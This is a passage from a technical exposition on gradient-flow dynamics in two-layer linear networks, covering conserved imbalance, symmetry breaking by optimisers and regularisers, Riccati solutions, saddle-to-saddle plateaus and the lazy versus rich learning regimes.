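The flow is perpendicular to all h² directions but has fewer than h² conservation laws, because a sequence of moves can lead somewhere that no single move points. Similarly, a car's wheels prevent it from moving sideways at any moment, but a driver can still shift it sideways by steering back and forth. Successive gradients from different datasets can rotate the hidden layer, although no single gradient points along a rotation. In the example at width 2, the flow can move in only four directions at any moment, but combinations of these moves reach a five-dimensional surface. Marcotte and colleagues count the conservation laws by working out which further directions such combinations make possible.

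### What a small start selects

Balanced weights have D = 0, and they are the points of least norm on their orbit. To prove this, write G as a stretch along some perpendicular axes of the hidden layer, followed by a rotation or reflection. The second part changes no lengths. Before stretching, rotate the hidden layer so that the axes of the stretch become the units. A rotation Q turns D into Q D Q^T, so the weights are still balanced, and each unit's input and output weights have the same squared length, a. Stretching the unit by a factor p changes its contribution to the squared norm from 2a to

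a (p² + 1/p²) = 2a + a (p − 1/p)²

which is never smaller. If the weights are not balanced, one can rotate the hidden layer until D is diagonal, find a unit whose input and output weights differ in length, and lower the norm by rescaling it.

Some orbits contain no balanced point. When D is zero, M M^T equals (W2 W2^T)², so both layers have the same rank as M. Every hidden direction along which a balanced network has nonzero weights therefore contributes to its function. At width 2, this rules out balanced points in the two larger orbits of the fibre of diag(3, 0).

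Small initial weights are nearly balanced because D is quadratic in them. If the weights start at around 0.01, the entries of D start at around 0.0001 and stay there while the weights grow to about 1. Wendin and Altafini call the resulting layers "synchronized" because their singular values stay nearly identical throughout training.

On the three-dimensional saddle orbit with M = diag(3, 0), only the first column p of W1 and the first row q of W2 are nonzero, and p · q = 3. Balance requires p p^T = q q^T, so p = q and |p| = √3. The balanced points therefore form a circle, and the flow from small initial weights comes close to the orbit only near this circle. The weights can also leave the saddle fastest from these points.

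The initial weights determine where on the circle the flow arrives. While the weights are small, p grows at the rate 3q and q at the rate 3p, so their sum grows like e^(3t) and their difference decays. By the end of the first plateau, both vectors point in the direction that p + q had at time zero. If p starts at (0.01, 0) and q at (0, 0.01), each vector ends up at 45 degrees, and the two units share the strong mode equally.

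The global minima behave in the same way. Balance leaves only the minimum-norm solutions of Braun and colleagues, in which the similarities between inputs are meaningful but single units are not. If the initial weights are independent Gaussians with one standard deviation per layer, rotating the hidden layer doesn't change their distribution, so every final angle is equally likely. The units will therefore lie within 5 degrees of the modes by chance in one run out of nine.

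Training from large initial weights leads to a different solution. Suppose W1 starts at 10 times the identity and W2 at zero, so D is 100 times the identity. At the end of training, the products of the two pairs of weights must be 3 and 1, while the difference of squares in each pair is still 100. The first layer therefore ends at about diag(10.004, 10.000) and the second at about diag(0.300, 0.100). This is a simple case of lazy learning. Nearly all the learning takes place in the second layer and the hidden vectors barely change, so one can learn almost nothing about the target from the hidden layer.

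### What breaks the law in practice

Practical training uses finite steps, random batches and often weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Each can change D and so move the weights to another part of the orbit.

Weight decay adds −λ W1 and −λ W2 to the two rates of change, so dD/dt = −2λD. The imbalance D therefore shrinks as e^(−2λt), whatever the data. With λ = 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.1, it halves in about 35,000 steps.

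A gradient descent step of size η changes D by

η² (W2^T E E^T W2 − W1 E^T E W1^T)

The terms of order η cancel. In a network with one unit, one input and one output, with weights a and b and error e, each step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²e². If training starts from small, nearly balanced weights on the mode of strength 3, with initial product ab = 0.000001, these factors reduce the imbalance by about 19% over all of training when η = 0.01, and by about 2% when η = 0.001.

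The minimum also becomes flatter as the imbalance a² − b² shrinks toward zero. At a solution with ab = s, the largest Hessian eigenvalue is a² + b², which equals the square root of (a² − b²)² + 4s². *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) derives this flattening exactly for two-factor models.

Kunin and colleagues tested the theory on VGG-16, a large convolutional network, which they trained on the small photographs of Tiny ImageNet for 100 epochs with a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 256 images. Like all ReLU networks, VGG-16 conserves only the differences in squared length for individual units, which here are channels. Their formula, which combines weight decay with the accumulated difference between the layers' squared gradients, matched the measured differences almost perfectly. With enough weight decay, the differences decayed exponentially towards zero. With less, they could rise or fall,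 because either layer can have the larger gradients. The experiment tests the explanation of how the conservation law breaks. It doesn't show that the final imbalance can be predicted from the start of training alone, because the formula uses the gradients that occurred during training.

Conservation laws are broken most strongly at the edge of stability, where the largest Hessian eigenvalue is close to 2/η (η is the learning rate) and the weights oscillate. *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that the difference between the layers' squared norms drifts by less than 0.003% at small learning rates. At larger learning rates, the total drift follows a power law in η with a non-integer exponent.

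Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis analyse the oscillating phase with the central flow, a differential equation for the average path of the weights. In the one-unit network, the imbalance always shrinks while the weights oscillate and freezes when the oscillation ends, usually before it reaches zero. Its final size is at most

2 √(1/η² − s²)

For s = 3 and η = 0.1, this limit is about 19, so gradient descent can't settle at the solution that gradient flow reaches from the large start, where the imbalance is 100. In simulations from three random starts, gradient flow kept the imbalance constant, while gradient descent changed it by an amount comparable to its initial size.

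For wider networks, they show that a single oscillating direction can break at most one combination of the conservation laws at any setting of the weights. With k such directions, the limit is k(k+1)/2 combinations. They haven't yet worked out how many independent laws hold throughout a training run.

### Noise and momentum

Random batches have a similar effect through a different route. The gradient from every batch is perpendicular to the orbit, as Kunin and colleagues point out, so to first order the noise can't change D. The second-order term remains, and it doesn't vanish at a minimum if the training outputs are noisy. Suppose that each output has independent noise of variance σ², the inputs are whitened, and training uses one example at a time. Near a perfect solution, D then changes on average by

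η²σ² (n W2^T W2 − m W1 W1^T)

per step. If there are as many inputs as outputs, this amounts to dD/dt = −nησ² D, so in the running example the noise shrinks the imbalance just as a weight decay of strength ησ² would. With different numbers of inputs and outputs, D settles at a nonzero value. A network with eight inputs and two outputs ends with a squared norm four times as large in its first layer as in its second.

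*Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) proves a general version of this result. For a broad class of continuous symmetries, stochastic gradient descent approaches a unique point along the directions in which the loss is constant, wherever it starts. Gradient descent without noise does not, and its solution depends strongly on where it starts. In the running example, however, the noise selects a value of D but not an angle for the hidden layer. The average change in D has the same form after any rotation of the hidden layer, so the angle can keep drifting, as in the models of representational drift.

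Momentum, which makes each step repeat part of the previous one, almost reverses the roles of the two kinds of symmetry. In the continuous limit, the weights move like a particle with friction, whose acceleration is minus the gradient minus γ times the velocity. Rotations now yield a law, because the angular momentum of the hidden layer shrinks like e^(−γt) regardless of the loss, but D is generally no longer constant. *Keep the Momentum* (2024) extends the search for conservation laws to such dynamics, where the conserved quantities can depend on the velocity and the time as well as the weights.

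### Penalties and optimisers that leave fewer symmetries

Gradient descent, with or without noise and momentum, respects every rotation of the hidden layer. Training can favor some units over rotated ones only if something treats the individual coordinates differently.

An L2 penalty, (λ/2) times the sum of all squared weights, doesn't single out particular units. It removes shears and rescalings from the symmetries of the loss, but rotations preserve lengths, so O(h) remains. The best solution is balanced and reduces the strength of each mode from s to s − λ. With λ = 0.1, the strengths in the example are 2.9 and 0.9, and the angle is still free.

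An L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, reduces the symmetry to signed permutations, which reorder the units and flip their signs. The penalty is 5.46 at the reference solution and 7.73 after a 45-degree rotation, and no other perfect solution has a lower penalty than the reference. A small L1 penalty therefore gives each unit one mode here, but this depends on the modes lying along the input and output axes. The penalty tends to produce weights with many zeros, so if the modes mixed several inputs, the units with the fewest connections might not match them.

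Dropout sets each hidden value to zero with probability p at every training step and multiplies the others by 1/(1 − p). Averaged over these choices, the loss gains an extra term,

p/(1 − p) · ½ · Σ (squared length of unit i's input weights) · (squared length of its output weights)

This term is p/(1 − p) times the sum of the losses from deleting each unit of a perfect network, one at a time. Permuting or rescaling the units leaves it unchanged, but rotating them generally doesn't. At p = ½, the term is 5 at the reference solution, 8 after the shear with c = 1, and 4 after a 45-degree rotation, the lowest value on the orbit. Dropout thus selects particular units, but they mix the two modes equally, so breaking the rotational symmetry isn't enough to align units with modes.

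Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradient. Without memory of past gradients, it uses only the sign of each weight's gradient and moves every weight at the same speed. A rotation changes the signs of the gradient's coordinates in complicated ways, so the only symmetries left are signed permutations.

One can follow this version of Adam by hand from a very small start. Each weight from an input to a unit soon has the same sign as the weight from that unit to the matching output, and then both grow at the same speed. In half of all random starts, the resulting pattern of signs is [1 1; 1 −1], up to changes in the order and signs of the units. M then stays diagonal, and the weights end at

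W1 = [√1.5 √0.5; √1.5 −√0.5],  W2 = W1^T

This is the reference solution rotated by 45 degrees, with the sign of one unit then flipped. Gradient flow could have ended at any angle, but the coordinate-wise rule ends at this one, even if the two networks started at the same weights. The coordinate-wise rule also finishes learning the weaker mode first, because all the weights grow at the same rate and the weaker mode needs smaller weights.

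Muon takes a whole gradient matrix with singular value decomposition U S V^T and replaces it with U V^T, which sets all the nonzero singular values to one. Rotating the gradient rotates the result in the same way, so Muon preserves the O(h) symmetry. But it doesn't conserve D. In the one-unit network it moves both weights at the same speed, which keeps a − b constant instead of a² − b².

| Training procedure | Symmetry that remains | Solution that it favours at width 2 |
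|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from small weights | O(h) | Nearly balanced, any angle |
| Equal L2 penalty | O(h) | Balanced, any angle |
| Muon | O(h) | No preferred angle |
| L1 penalty | Signed permutations | One mode per unit |
| Dropout | Permutations and rescalings | Both modes shared equally |
| Adam without memory | Signed permutations | Both modes shared equally, from half of small random starts |

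The entry for dropout describes the averaged loss. Gradient descent on that loss respects only the signed permutations, because it doesn't respect rescalings.

Large models provide some evidence that coordinate-wise optimisers create a privileged basis. In a transformer, the layers read from and add to a shared vector called the residual stream. Little in the architecture distinguishes this vector's individual coordinates from other directions, yet a few coordinates take unusually large values. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage and others (2023) ruled out layer normalisation and the limited precision of computer arithmetic as causes, and provisionally concluded that Adam's separate scaling of each coordinate was responsible.

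In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training*, Park and others (2025) trained a language model of 1.4 billion parameters with Muon and measured its excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian distribution and large when a few values are extreme. It was 0.04, compared with about 1,819 in a standard model. They also changed the normalisation and the handling of the embeddings, so the difference can't all be attributed to the optimiser. Large values along a coordinate are evidence that the coordinate is special, but they don't show that it represents anything.

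### The linear autoencoder as a test case

An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a hidden layer. If the network is linear and has fewer hidden units than inputs, it can keep only some directions of the input. It reproduces the input best when it keeps the directions in which the data vary most, called the principal directions.

Suppose a linear network with two hidden units is trained to reproduce three uncorrelated inputs with variances 9, 1 and 0.1. The loss is half the average squared length of x − W2 W1 x, and its minimum is at M = W2 W1 = diag(1, 1, 0). This M determines the plane of the first two principal directions but does not distinguish between them, since it multiplies both by one. Any invertible G gives another minimum, so the units can read any two independent combinations of the first two inputs. Starting from small weights removes the freedom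 to shear these combinations but leaves the freedom to rotate them.

Now add an equal L2 penalty with coefficient λ. Keeping a direction of variance v at strength u costs ½v(1 − u)² + λu, which is lowest at

u = 1 − λ/v

With λ = 0.5, the two strengths are 0.94 and 0.5. The penalty shrinks lower-variance directions more, so the singular value decomposition of W2 now gives the principal directions in order. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and others, 2019) proves this in general. The hidden layer can still rotate freely, so one has to compute the decomposition to find the directions and can't read them from the units.

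*Regularized Linear Autoencoders Recover the Principal Components, Eventually* (Bao and others, 2020) gives each unit its own penalty. If a unit with penalty λ carries a direction of variance v, the lowest loss is λ − λ²/(2v). For penalties of 0.2 and 0.4 and directions of variance 9 and 1, the total loss is 0.518 when the unit with the smaller penalty carries the direction of variance 9, and 0.571 when the assignment is reversed. In the best solution, each unit carries exactly one principal direction, with smaller penalties matched to larger variances, and only the sign of each unit remains free.

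The word "eventually" in the title refers to the speed. Turning the hidden layer by an angle θ from its best position, without changing the strengths, raises the cost by

(λ2 − λ1)(u1 − u2) sin²θ

which is at most about 0.076 here. Losing the first principal direction altogether would raise the reconstruction error by about 4.5. Gradient descent therefore finds the plane quickly and turns the units into place slowly. Bao and others show that the problem gets worse as the number of units grows. They find the same slow convergence with a version of nested dropout, which makes the first few units reconstruct the input without the later ones, and they propose a modified update that turns the hidden layer faster.

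### Units that cannot go below zero

With unequal penalties, the designer chooses the order of the units. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington and others, 2022) studies two constraints that treat all units alike. Activity can't be negative, as with the firing rates of neurons, and both activity and weights are penalized for the energy they use. The paper proves that these constraints can make each unit selective for a single factor of the task, even in linear networks.

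A small calculation shows how. Let two factors vary independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, and let the hidden layer hold a rotated copy of them. Each unit then needs a constant added to its value to keep it from going below zero. At an angle θ, the constant is |cos θ| + |sin θ|, and the average squared activity of the two units together is

2/3 + 2 (1 + |sin 2θ|)

The energy is 2.67 if each unit carries one factor and 4.67 if the units are rotated by 45 degrees. It rises because a unit that adds the factors together needs a larger offset to stay at or above zero when both are at their lowest values. Without the limit at zero, rotation would not change the energy. With both the limit and the energy term, the only remaining symmetries are permutations of the units.

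The preference depends on the data. If the two factors never took extreme values together, and their joint values filled a disc instead of a square, no angle would be preferred. Dorrell and others (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, find more generally that the preference depends on the range of combinations the factors can take and doesn't require the factors to be statistically independent.

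## What should one track during training instead of units?

Gradient descent from small weights decides what the network computes but leaves the angle of the hidden layer to chance. A quantity that describes a training run should therefore be the same after any rotation of the hidden layer. The end-to-end matrix M meets this condition, since the whole of GL(h) leaves it unchanged, and it determines the outputs and the loss. But it doesn't determine its own future, because its rate of change also depends on the separate layers:

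dM/dt = W2 W2^T E + E W1^T W1

If both layers are zero, M is zero and stays zero. If W1 is ten times the identity and W2 is zero, M is also zero, but it grows at the rate 100 E.

The missing information is in the matrices W1^T W1 and W2 W2^T. The first contains the similarities between inputs. Entry (j, k) of the second is the dot product of the weight vectors from the hidden layer to outputs j and k. Rotations of the hidden layer preserve both matrices, but shears do not preserve the first.

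The third quantity is the conserved imbalance D = W1 W1^T − W2^T W2. Rotations change D but not its eigenvalues, which distinguish one kind of run from another.

### When M is enough

For balanced weights, where D is zero, M M^T equals (W2 W2^T)² and M^T M equals (W1^T W1)². Neither W2 W2^T nor W1^T W1 has negative eigenvalues, so each is the unique square root of this kind, and the equation for M becomes

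dM/dt = (M M^T)^½ E + E (M^T M)^½

M now determines how it changes. The singular value decomposition of the current M gives its input directions, output directions and strengths σ1, σ2 and so on. The part of M that maps the j-th input direction to the i-th output direction changes at a rate of σi + σj times the corresponding part of the error. The network therefore corrects errors fastest in the directions where M is already strong.

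At M = diag(3, 0), these factors are 6 for the top left entry, 3 for the two off-diagonal entries and 0 for the bottom right one. All the remaining error is in the bottom right entry, so M stops changing and the learning curve has its second plateau. If gradient descent were applied to M directly, every entry would have the factor 1, and the loss would fall as 5e^(−2t) without a plateau.

### An equation that does not mention the width

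For other starting weights, it helps to put all the rotation-invariant quantities into one matrix. Let Q be W1^T stacked on top of W2. It has n + m rows and h columns, and column i contains the input weights of unit i above its output weights. Then

QQ^T = [W1^T W1, M^T; M, W2 W2^T]

At a given width, two weight settings have the same QQ^T exactly when a rotation or reflection of the hidden layer turns one into the other. So QQ^T determines the weights up to the choice of axes in the hidden layer. It also determines the conserved quantities, since flipping the signs of the last m rows of QQ^T gives a matrix with the same nonzero eigenvalues as D.

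Under gradient flow, its blocks obey

d(W1^T W1)/dt = E^T M + M^T E
dM/dt = W2 W2^T E + E W1^T W1
d(W2 W2^T)/dt = E M^T + M E^T

Since E = T − M, the right-hand sides depend only on the blocks. The system is therefore closed whether or not the weights are balanced, and h does not appear in it.

The width h affects QQ^T and M only by capping their rank at h. In the running example, QQ^T is a symmetric 4 by 4 matrix with ten independent entries, whether the network has four hidden units or a hundred. For a typical start at width 100, D has four nonzero eigenvalues that stay fixed during training. This leaves six degrees of freedom, the same number found by counting conservation laws for the 400 weights.

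The 4 by 100 matrix Q has rank at most 4, so some rotation of the hidden layer leaves nonzero weights in only four units. Gradient descent commutes with this rotation, and the weights of the other 96 units stay at zero. Every width-100 network in the example therefore has a corresponding width-4 network that computes the same function throughout training. The four units of that smaller network have no particular relation to the original hundred.

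### The Riccati equation

For balanced weights and whitened inputs, the system has an explicit solution. The columns of Q move at the rate [0 E^T; E 0] Q. Balance turns the part of this that contains M into ½ QQ^T Q, which leaves

dQ/dt = F Q − ½ QQ^T Q,  F = [0 T^T; T 0]

and therefore

d(QQ^T)/dt = F QQ^T + QQ^T F − (QQ^T)²

This is a matrix Riccati equation, a type that control engineers know how to solve. It goes back to Fukumizu (1998), in *Effect of Batch Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, a study of overtraining in networks with more hidden units than the true function needs. With Q0 for the starting weights and K(t) for the integral of e^(2Fτ) from τ = 0 to t, the solution is

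QQ^T(t) = e^(Ft) Q0 [I + Q0^T K(t) Q0]^-1 Q0^T e^(Ft)

The factor e^(Ft) Q0 is what the weights would be if the error stayed at T. F has the eigenvalues s and −s for each mode of the target, so this factor grows exponentially along the modes. The inverse in the middle stops the growth as the network fits the target. None of the factors can change the rank, so QQ^T keeps its starting rank throughout training, though some of its eigenvalues may shrink towards zero.

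Braun, Dominé and colleagues (2022), in *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge*, list the assumptions of Fukumizu's version: equal numbers of inputs and outputs, whitened inputs, balanced weights, and full rank for both the target and the starting M. They remove the first assumption and rewrite the formula with decaying exponentials, because the growing ones make it numerically unstable. They compare the predicted loss with gradient descent in 50 randomly chosen networks, at learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.05. The discrepancy shrinks with the learning rate, as expected, because the formula is exact only for infinitely small steps.

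Their convergence theorem has one more condition, which rules out balanced starts from which training fails. Suppose M starts at diag(0.001, −0.001), with weights of equal size in both layers. For the second mode, the input weight a and the output weight b satisfy a = −b, and gradient flow preserves this relation. Both weights decay to zero, so the network never learns the mode and the loss stays at 0.5. Any small imbalance that makes a + b nonzero prevents this, because the sum then grows like e^t. Exact balance is therefore a convenient approximation to a small random start, but not a good target.

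### Solving for one mode

If M starts diagonal with positive entries and the weights are balanced, the equation for M splits into the single-mode equations behind the first learning curve. With a for the strength that a mode has reached,

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

The quickest way to solve this is to follow the ratio a/(s − a) of the learned part to the missing part. Its logarithm increases at the constant rate 2s, so

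a/(s − a) = e^(2st) · a(0)/(s − a(0))

Solving for a gives the S-shaped curve of Saxe and colleagues. A mode reaches half its strength when the ratio is 1, at time

t = (1/2s) log((s − a(0))/a(0))

With a(0) = 0.001, this is 1.33 for the mode of strength 3 and 3.45 for the mode of strength 1. The loss steps from 5 to about 0.5 and then to 0. The middle step is a shoulder more than a plateau, because the weak mode is already 5% learned at time 2. A smaller start makes the steps sharper:

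| a(0) | Strong mode half learned | Weak mode half learned | Weak mode's strength when the strong one is half learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 1.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.001 | 1.33 | 3.45 | 0.014 |
| 0.000001 | 2.49 | 6.91 | 0.0001 |

A random start isn't diagonal, so the modes interfere at first. For some balanced starts, one can follow the interference exactly. Let W2 be the transpose of W1, so that M = W1^T W1 is symmetric. The equation becomes dM/dt = TM + MT − 2M², and the inverse of M then obeys a linear equation with the solution

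M(t)^-1 = e^(−Tt) M(0)^-1 e^(−Tt) + (I − e^(−2Tt)) T^-1

This is the form that Braun, Dominé and colleagues use to study how the modes decouple. Take the start

W1 = √0.001 [0.8 0; 0.6 1],  W2 = W1^T

for which M(0) = 0.001 [1 0.6; 0.6 1]. The off-diagonal entries, which the target doesn't want, grow from 0.0006 to about 0.065 at time 1.45, while the strong mode is rising. They fall to 0.004 by time 3. The strong mode reaches half strength at 1.33, as before, and the weak mode at 3.68 instead of 3.45. The single-mode formula is therefore a good description of this run, with a small delay that comes from the overlap between the modes in the hidden layer.

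### What the units do in the same run

The diagonal start that produced the learning curve at the beginning gave each unit one mode, so the units appeared to take turns: unit 1 learned first, and unit 2 waited. Here are the input weights of both units for the start above, which has nearly the same loss curve:

| Time | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Singular values of M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.03, 0.00) | (0.02, 0.03) | 0.0016, 0.0004 |
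| 2 | (1.37, −0.10) | (1.03, 0.16) | 2.95, 0.03 |
| End | (1.39, −0.60) | (1.04, 0.80) | 3, 1 |

Both units learn the strong mode together during the first drop in the loss, and both add some of the weak mode during the second.

The general rule follows from balance. At the second plateau, M is close to 3 u1 v1^T, where v1 and u1 are the input and output directions of the strong mode. Balanced weights with this product have the form

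W1 = √3 q v1^T,  W2 = √3 u1 q^T

where q is a vector of length one in the hidden layer. Unit i therefore has the input weights √3 qi v1. Every unit responds to the same input direction, in an amount qi that the random start determines, and contributes 3qi² to the strength of the mode. In the run above, q is about (0.8, 0.6), the direction of the first column of W1 at the start, and the two contributions are 1.92 and 1.08.

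Deleting unit 1 at this plateau would raise the loss from 0.5 to 2.34, and deleting unit 2 would raise it to 1.08. Someone watching these numbers during training would see both units become important at the same time, and couldn't tell from them that the network had learned one mode rather than two.

The second, weaker mode then builds up along a hidden vector of its own. As Saxe and colleagues describe, the input and output weights of one mode align with each other, while the vectors of different modes push each other apart until they are perpendicular. In the example, the weak mode starts along (0, 1), which overlaps with q. Only the part perpendicular to q, with 64% of the squared length, helps the mode grow, which explains the delay from 3.45 to 3.68. The weak mode ends up along (−0.6, 0.8). At width 2, the hidden direction q at the second plateau therefore determines the final units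 up to a sign. In a wider network, the second vector can point in any hidden direction perpendicular to q, so each unit ends with a random mixture of modes.

Units take turns only if q lies along one of the axes. This almost never happens from a random start, and the loss curve doesn't show whether it has. The solution of Saxe and colleagues already includes an arbitrary rotation of the hidden layer, so the single-mode formula doesn't depend on which units carry the mode.

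The rank of M does advance step by step, if negligible singular values are counted as zero. Counted this way, the rank is the effective width, the smallest number of hidden units with which a linear network could compute nearly the same function. The exact rank is 2 throughout this run because the smaller singular value is never exactly zero. But at time 2 the singular values are 2.95 and 0.03, so a network with one hidden unit could compute nearly the same function. The singular values of M are therefore the natural thing to plot.

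### Why one direction gets ahead of the others

A small random start has no preferred direction, yet the weights soon line up with the strong mode. Zhang, Saxe and Latham explain this with a theorem on timescales in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, which first appeared in December 2025. While the weights are small, M is negligible and the error is close to T. The theorem replaces the error with T altogether, so that each unit's input weights w and output weights z follow linear equations:

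dz/dt = T w,  dw/dt = T^T z

Suppose the largest strength s1 occurs r times among the D = min(n, m) strengths of the target, where r is less than D, and the next largest strength is s(r+1). Let all the initial weights be independent Gaussians with a small standard deviation ε. When a unit's weights along the r strongest modes have grown to order 1, its weights in all other directions are almost surely no larger than order

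ε^(1 − s(r+1)/s1)

Weights along a mode of strength s grow like ε e^(st), so the strongest ones reach order 1 at about time log(1/ε)/s_1. By then, weights along the next mode have grown by a factor of ε^(−s_(r+1)/s_1) from their initial size ε, so they are of order ε^(1 − s_(r+1)/s_1), as claimed.

For the strengths 3 and 1, the exponent is 2/3. Starting weights of 0.001 then leave the other directions at around 0.01, and starting weights of 0.000001 leave them at around 0.0001. If the strengths were 1 and 0.9, the exponent would be only 0.1, and starting weights of 0.000001 would leave the other directions at around 0.25, too large to call the network rank one. Getting them down to 0.01 would require starting weights of 10^(−20). When the strengths are nearly equal, the steps may therefore not be visible at any practical starting scale.

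Linear relations between units persist under gradient flow, so weights of exactly rank one would stay at rank one, and the network would train as if it had a single hidden unit. Weights close to rank one follow nearly the same path for a while, and the network approaches the best function that one unit can compute, diag(3, 0), which is a saddle of the wider network. There the error is close to diag(0, 1), so the small remaining weights grow along the second mode, and the network then trains as if it had two hidden units.

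Zhang, Saxe and Latham plot this for a network with 50 hidden units, two inputs and two outputs. During the intermediate plateau, the input weight matrix has rank one, so the weights of all 50 units, plotted as points in the plane, lie on a single line through the origin. By the end of training, the matrix has rank two and the points spread over the plane.

If all the strengths are equal, the network learns all the directions at about the same time. Zhang, Saxe and Latham tested this in a network of width 100 with three modes whose strengths followed a power law. A flatter power law shortened the plateaus. With equal strengths, only the first plateau remained, and then the effective width jumped from zero to three. Small differences in timing can remain because the random start gives some directions more weight than others. For the target 2I and the start M(0) = 0.001 [1 0.6; 0.6 1], one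 direction reaches half strength at time 1.78 and the other at 2.13. This gap of 0.35 stays the same as the start shrinks, whereas the gap between modes of strength 3 and 1 grows without limit.

### How much of this is proved, and how well does it fit real data?

The theorem describes the linear equations, which stop being accurate when the weights reach order 1. Zhang, Saxe and Latham say that the argument for the rest of the path is heuristic. By their account, researchers had proved the full sequence from small random starts only for diagonal networks, in which each input has its own chain of weights. For fully connected linear networks, proofs existed for whitened inputs with weights already aligned to the modes. Outside that case, researchers understood the approach to the first saddle after the origin but not to the later ones. The Riccati solution covers the whole path for exactly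 balanced weights and whitened inputs, but a small random start is only approximately balanced.

Which saddles the weights visit is an open problem. With whitened inputs, one might expect the network to learn the strongest remaining mode next each time. With other inputs, the mode that grows fastest may not be the one that lowers the loss most. Suppose the second input of the running example has mean square 4 instead of 1. The loss becomes ½[(3 − M11)² + 4(1 − M22)²] for diagonal M, so learning the first mode lowers it by 4.5 and learning the second lowers it by only 2. But the early growth rates are the singular values of the correlation matrix between outputs and inputs, now 3 for the first mode and 4 for the second. From a(0) = 0.001, the second mode reaches half strength at time 0.86 and the first at 1.33. The network therefore learns the second mode first and passes near a saddle with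 loss 4.5, although another saddle with the same effective width has loss 2.

Zhang, Saxe and Latham also trained a linear network with 784 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and two outputs to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart. The inputs weren't whitened, and training used batches of 64 images rather than exact gradient flow. The largest singular value of W1 grew during the first drop in the loss, the second largest during the second, and the third stayed close to zero. These singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of W1^T W1, so they don't depend on the choice of units.

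The growth rates also predicted the length of the second plateau reasonably well. The rate was 3.90 for the digits 0 and 1 but only 1.38 for 3 and 5, which look more alike and had a longer plateau. The test covers four pairs of digits and at most two steps, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't show how far it extends when many modes have similar strength.

### Large starts that still have plateaus

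Training can also proceed in steps when the weights start far from the origin. The heuristic argument depends on the weights starting near a set of low-rank weights, and such sets include large weights too. Zhang, Saxe and Latham start a network from large low-rank weights with a small random perturbation. The loss drops immediately and only later goes through plateaus and S-shaped drops. They believe nobody had observed this regime before.

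In the running example, suppose both layers start at diag(0.001, 2). M is then about diag(0, 4), which is large, nearly rank one and wrong in both entries, and the loss is 9. The second entry quickly falls towards 1, bringing the loss to about 4.5 by time 1.5. The loss then flattens until the strong mode appears at time 2.49. This network learns the weak mode first because its starting weights were already large in that direction, not because of the data.

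A large random start of full rank is far from every low-rank set, and the steps disappear. Zhang, Saxe and Latham found that at intermediate scales the plateaus became less pronounced, but the network still learned approximately in order of increasing rank. According to Wendin and Altafini, training from a start far from the origin converges faster and learns all singular values at the same time. A network with a single input or a single output can't have intermediate steps from any start, because one hidden unit is enough for every function it can compute.

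### Fast learning is not always lazy learning

The hidden layer can change substantially even when the loss falls quickly and without plateaus, as Braun, Dominé and colleagues show. They trained networks on a small task that links living things to their place in a hierarchy, starting from small random weights, large random weights, or large balanced weights. All three networks ended with the same function. The network with small initial weights learned slowly and in steps, while the two with large initial weights learned quickly along exponential curves. The similarities in the hidden layer reflected the hierarchy in the networks that started from small random or large balanced weights, but not in the one that started from large random weights.

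The conservation law explains the result. Balanced weights stay balanced, and at the end of training W1^T W1 must then equal (T^T T)^½, however large the weights were at the start. The running example shows the same contrast:

| Starting weights | Loss curve | W1^T W1 at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both layers 0.001 times the identity | Two plateaus | diag(3, 1) |
| Both layers 2 times the identity | From 5 to 0.07 by time 0.5 | diag(3, 1) |
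| W1 = 10 times the identity, W2 = 0 | From 5 to almost 0 by time 0.05 | diag(100.09, 100.01) |

All three runs start at a loss of about 5 and end at M = diag(3, 1), so M does not distinguish them at the start or end of training. The last run is the earlier example of lazy learning, in which W1^T W1 barely changes.

Researchers describe lazy learning with a fixed neural tangent kernel, which measures how a gradient step on one example changes the output on another. For a two-layer linear network, this kernel can be computed from the inputs and the matrices W1^T W1 and W2 W2^T. If those two matrices barely change during training, the equation for the product M = W2 W1, dM/dt = W2 W2^T E + E W1^T W1, has nearly constant coefficients, and the error E decays exponentially.

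### How much imbalance removes the steps?

Suppose every hidden direction has the same imbalance, so that D = δI for some number δ. For one mode with input weight a and output weight b, the law a² − b² = δ lets one eliminate the individual weights. Their product u = ab then obeys

du/dt = √(δ² + 4u²) (s − u)

When δ = 0 and u is positive, this reduces to 2u(s − u) again. If δ is much larger than 2s, the square root stays close to δ, and u approaches s exponentially at a rate that no longer depends on s.

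The table gives the time at which each mode reaches half its strength if W1 starts at √δ times the identity and W2 at zero:

| δ | Mode of strength 3 | Mode of strength 1 | Ratio of the times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.57 | 4.15 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.068 | 0.069 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 1.00 |

M is zero at the start of all four runs. With the smallest imbalance, the network learns the modes one after the other, and with the largest it learns them together. Each mode has its own value of 2s to compare with the imbalance, so δ = 3 is already large for the weak mode but not for the strong one.

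Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solve the full matrix problem for this kind of start. The Riccati equation keeps its form, with the new matrix

F = [(δ/2)I, T^T; T, −(δ/2)I]

Its eigenvalues for a mode of strength s are plus and minus √(s² + δ²/4). For the strengths 3 and 1, the positive eigenvalues are 3 and 1 at δ = 0, 5.8 and 5.1 at δ = 10, and 50.1 and 50.0 at δ = 100. So as δ grows, the solution changes continuously from the stepwise regime, which they call rich, to the lazy one. They emphasise that the relative scale of the layers matters as well as the absolute scale of the weights.

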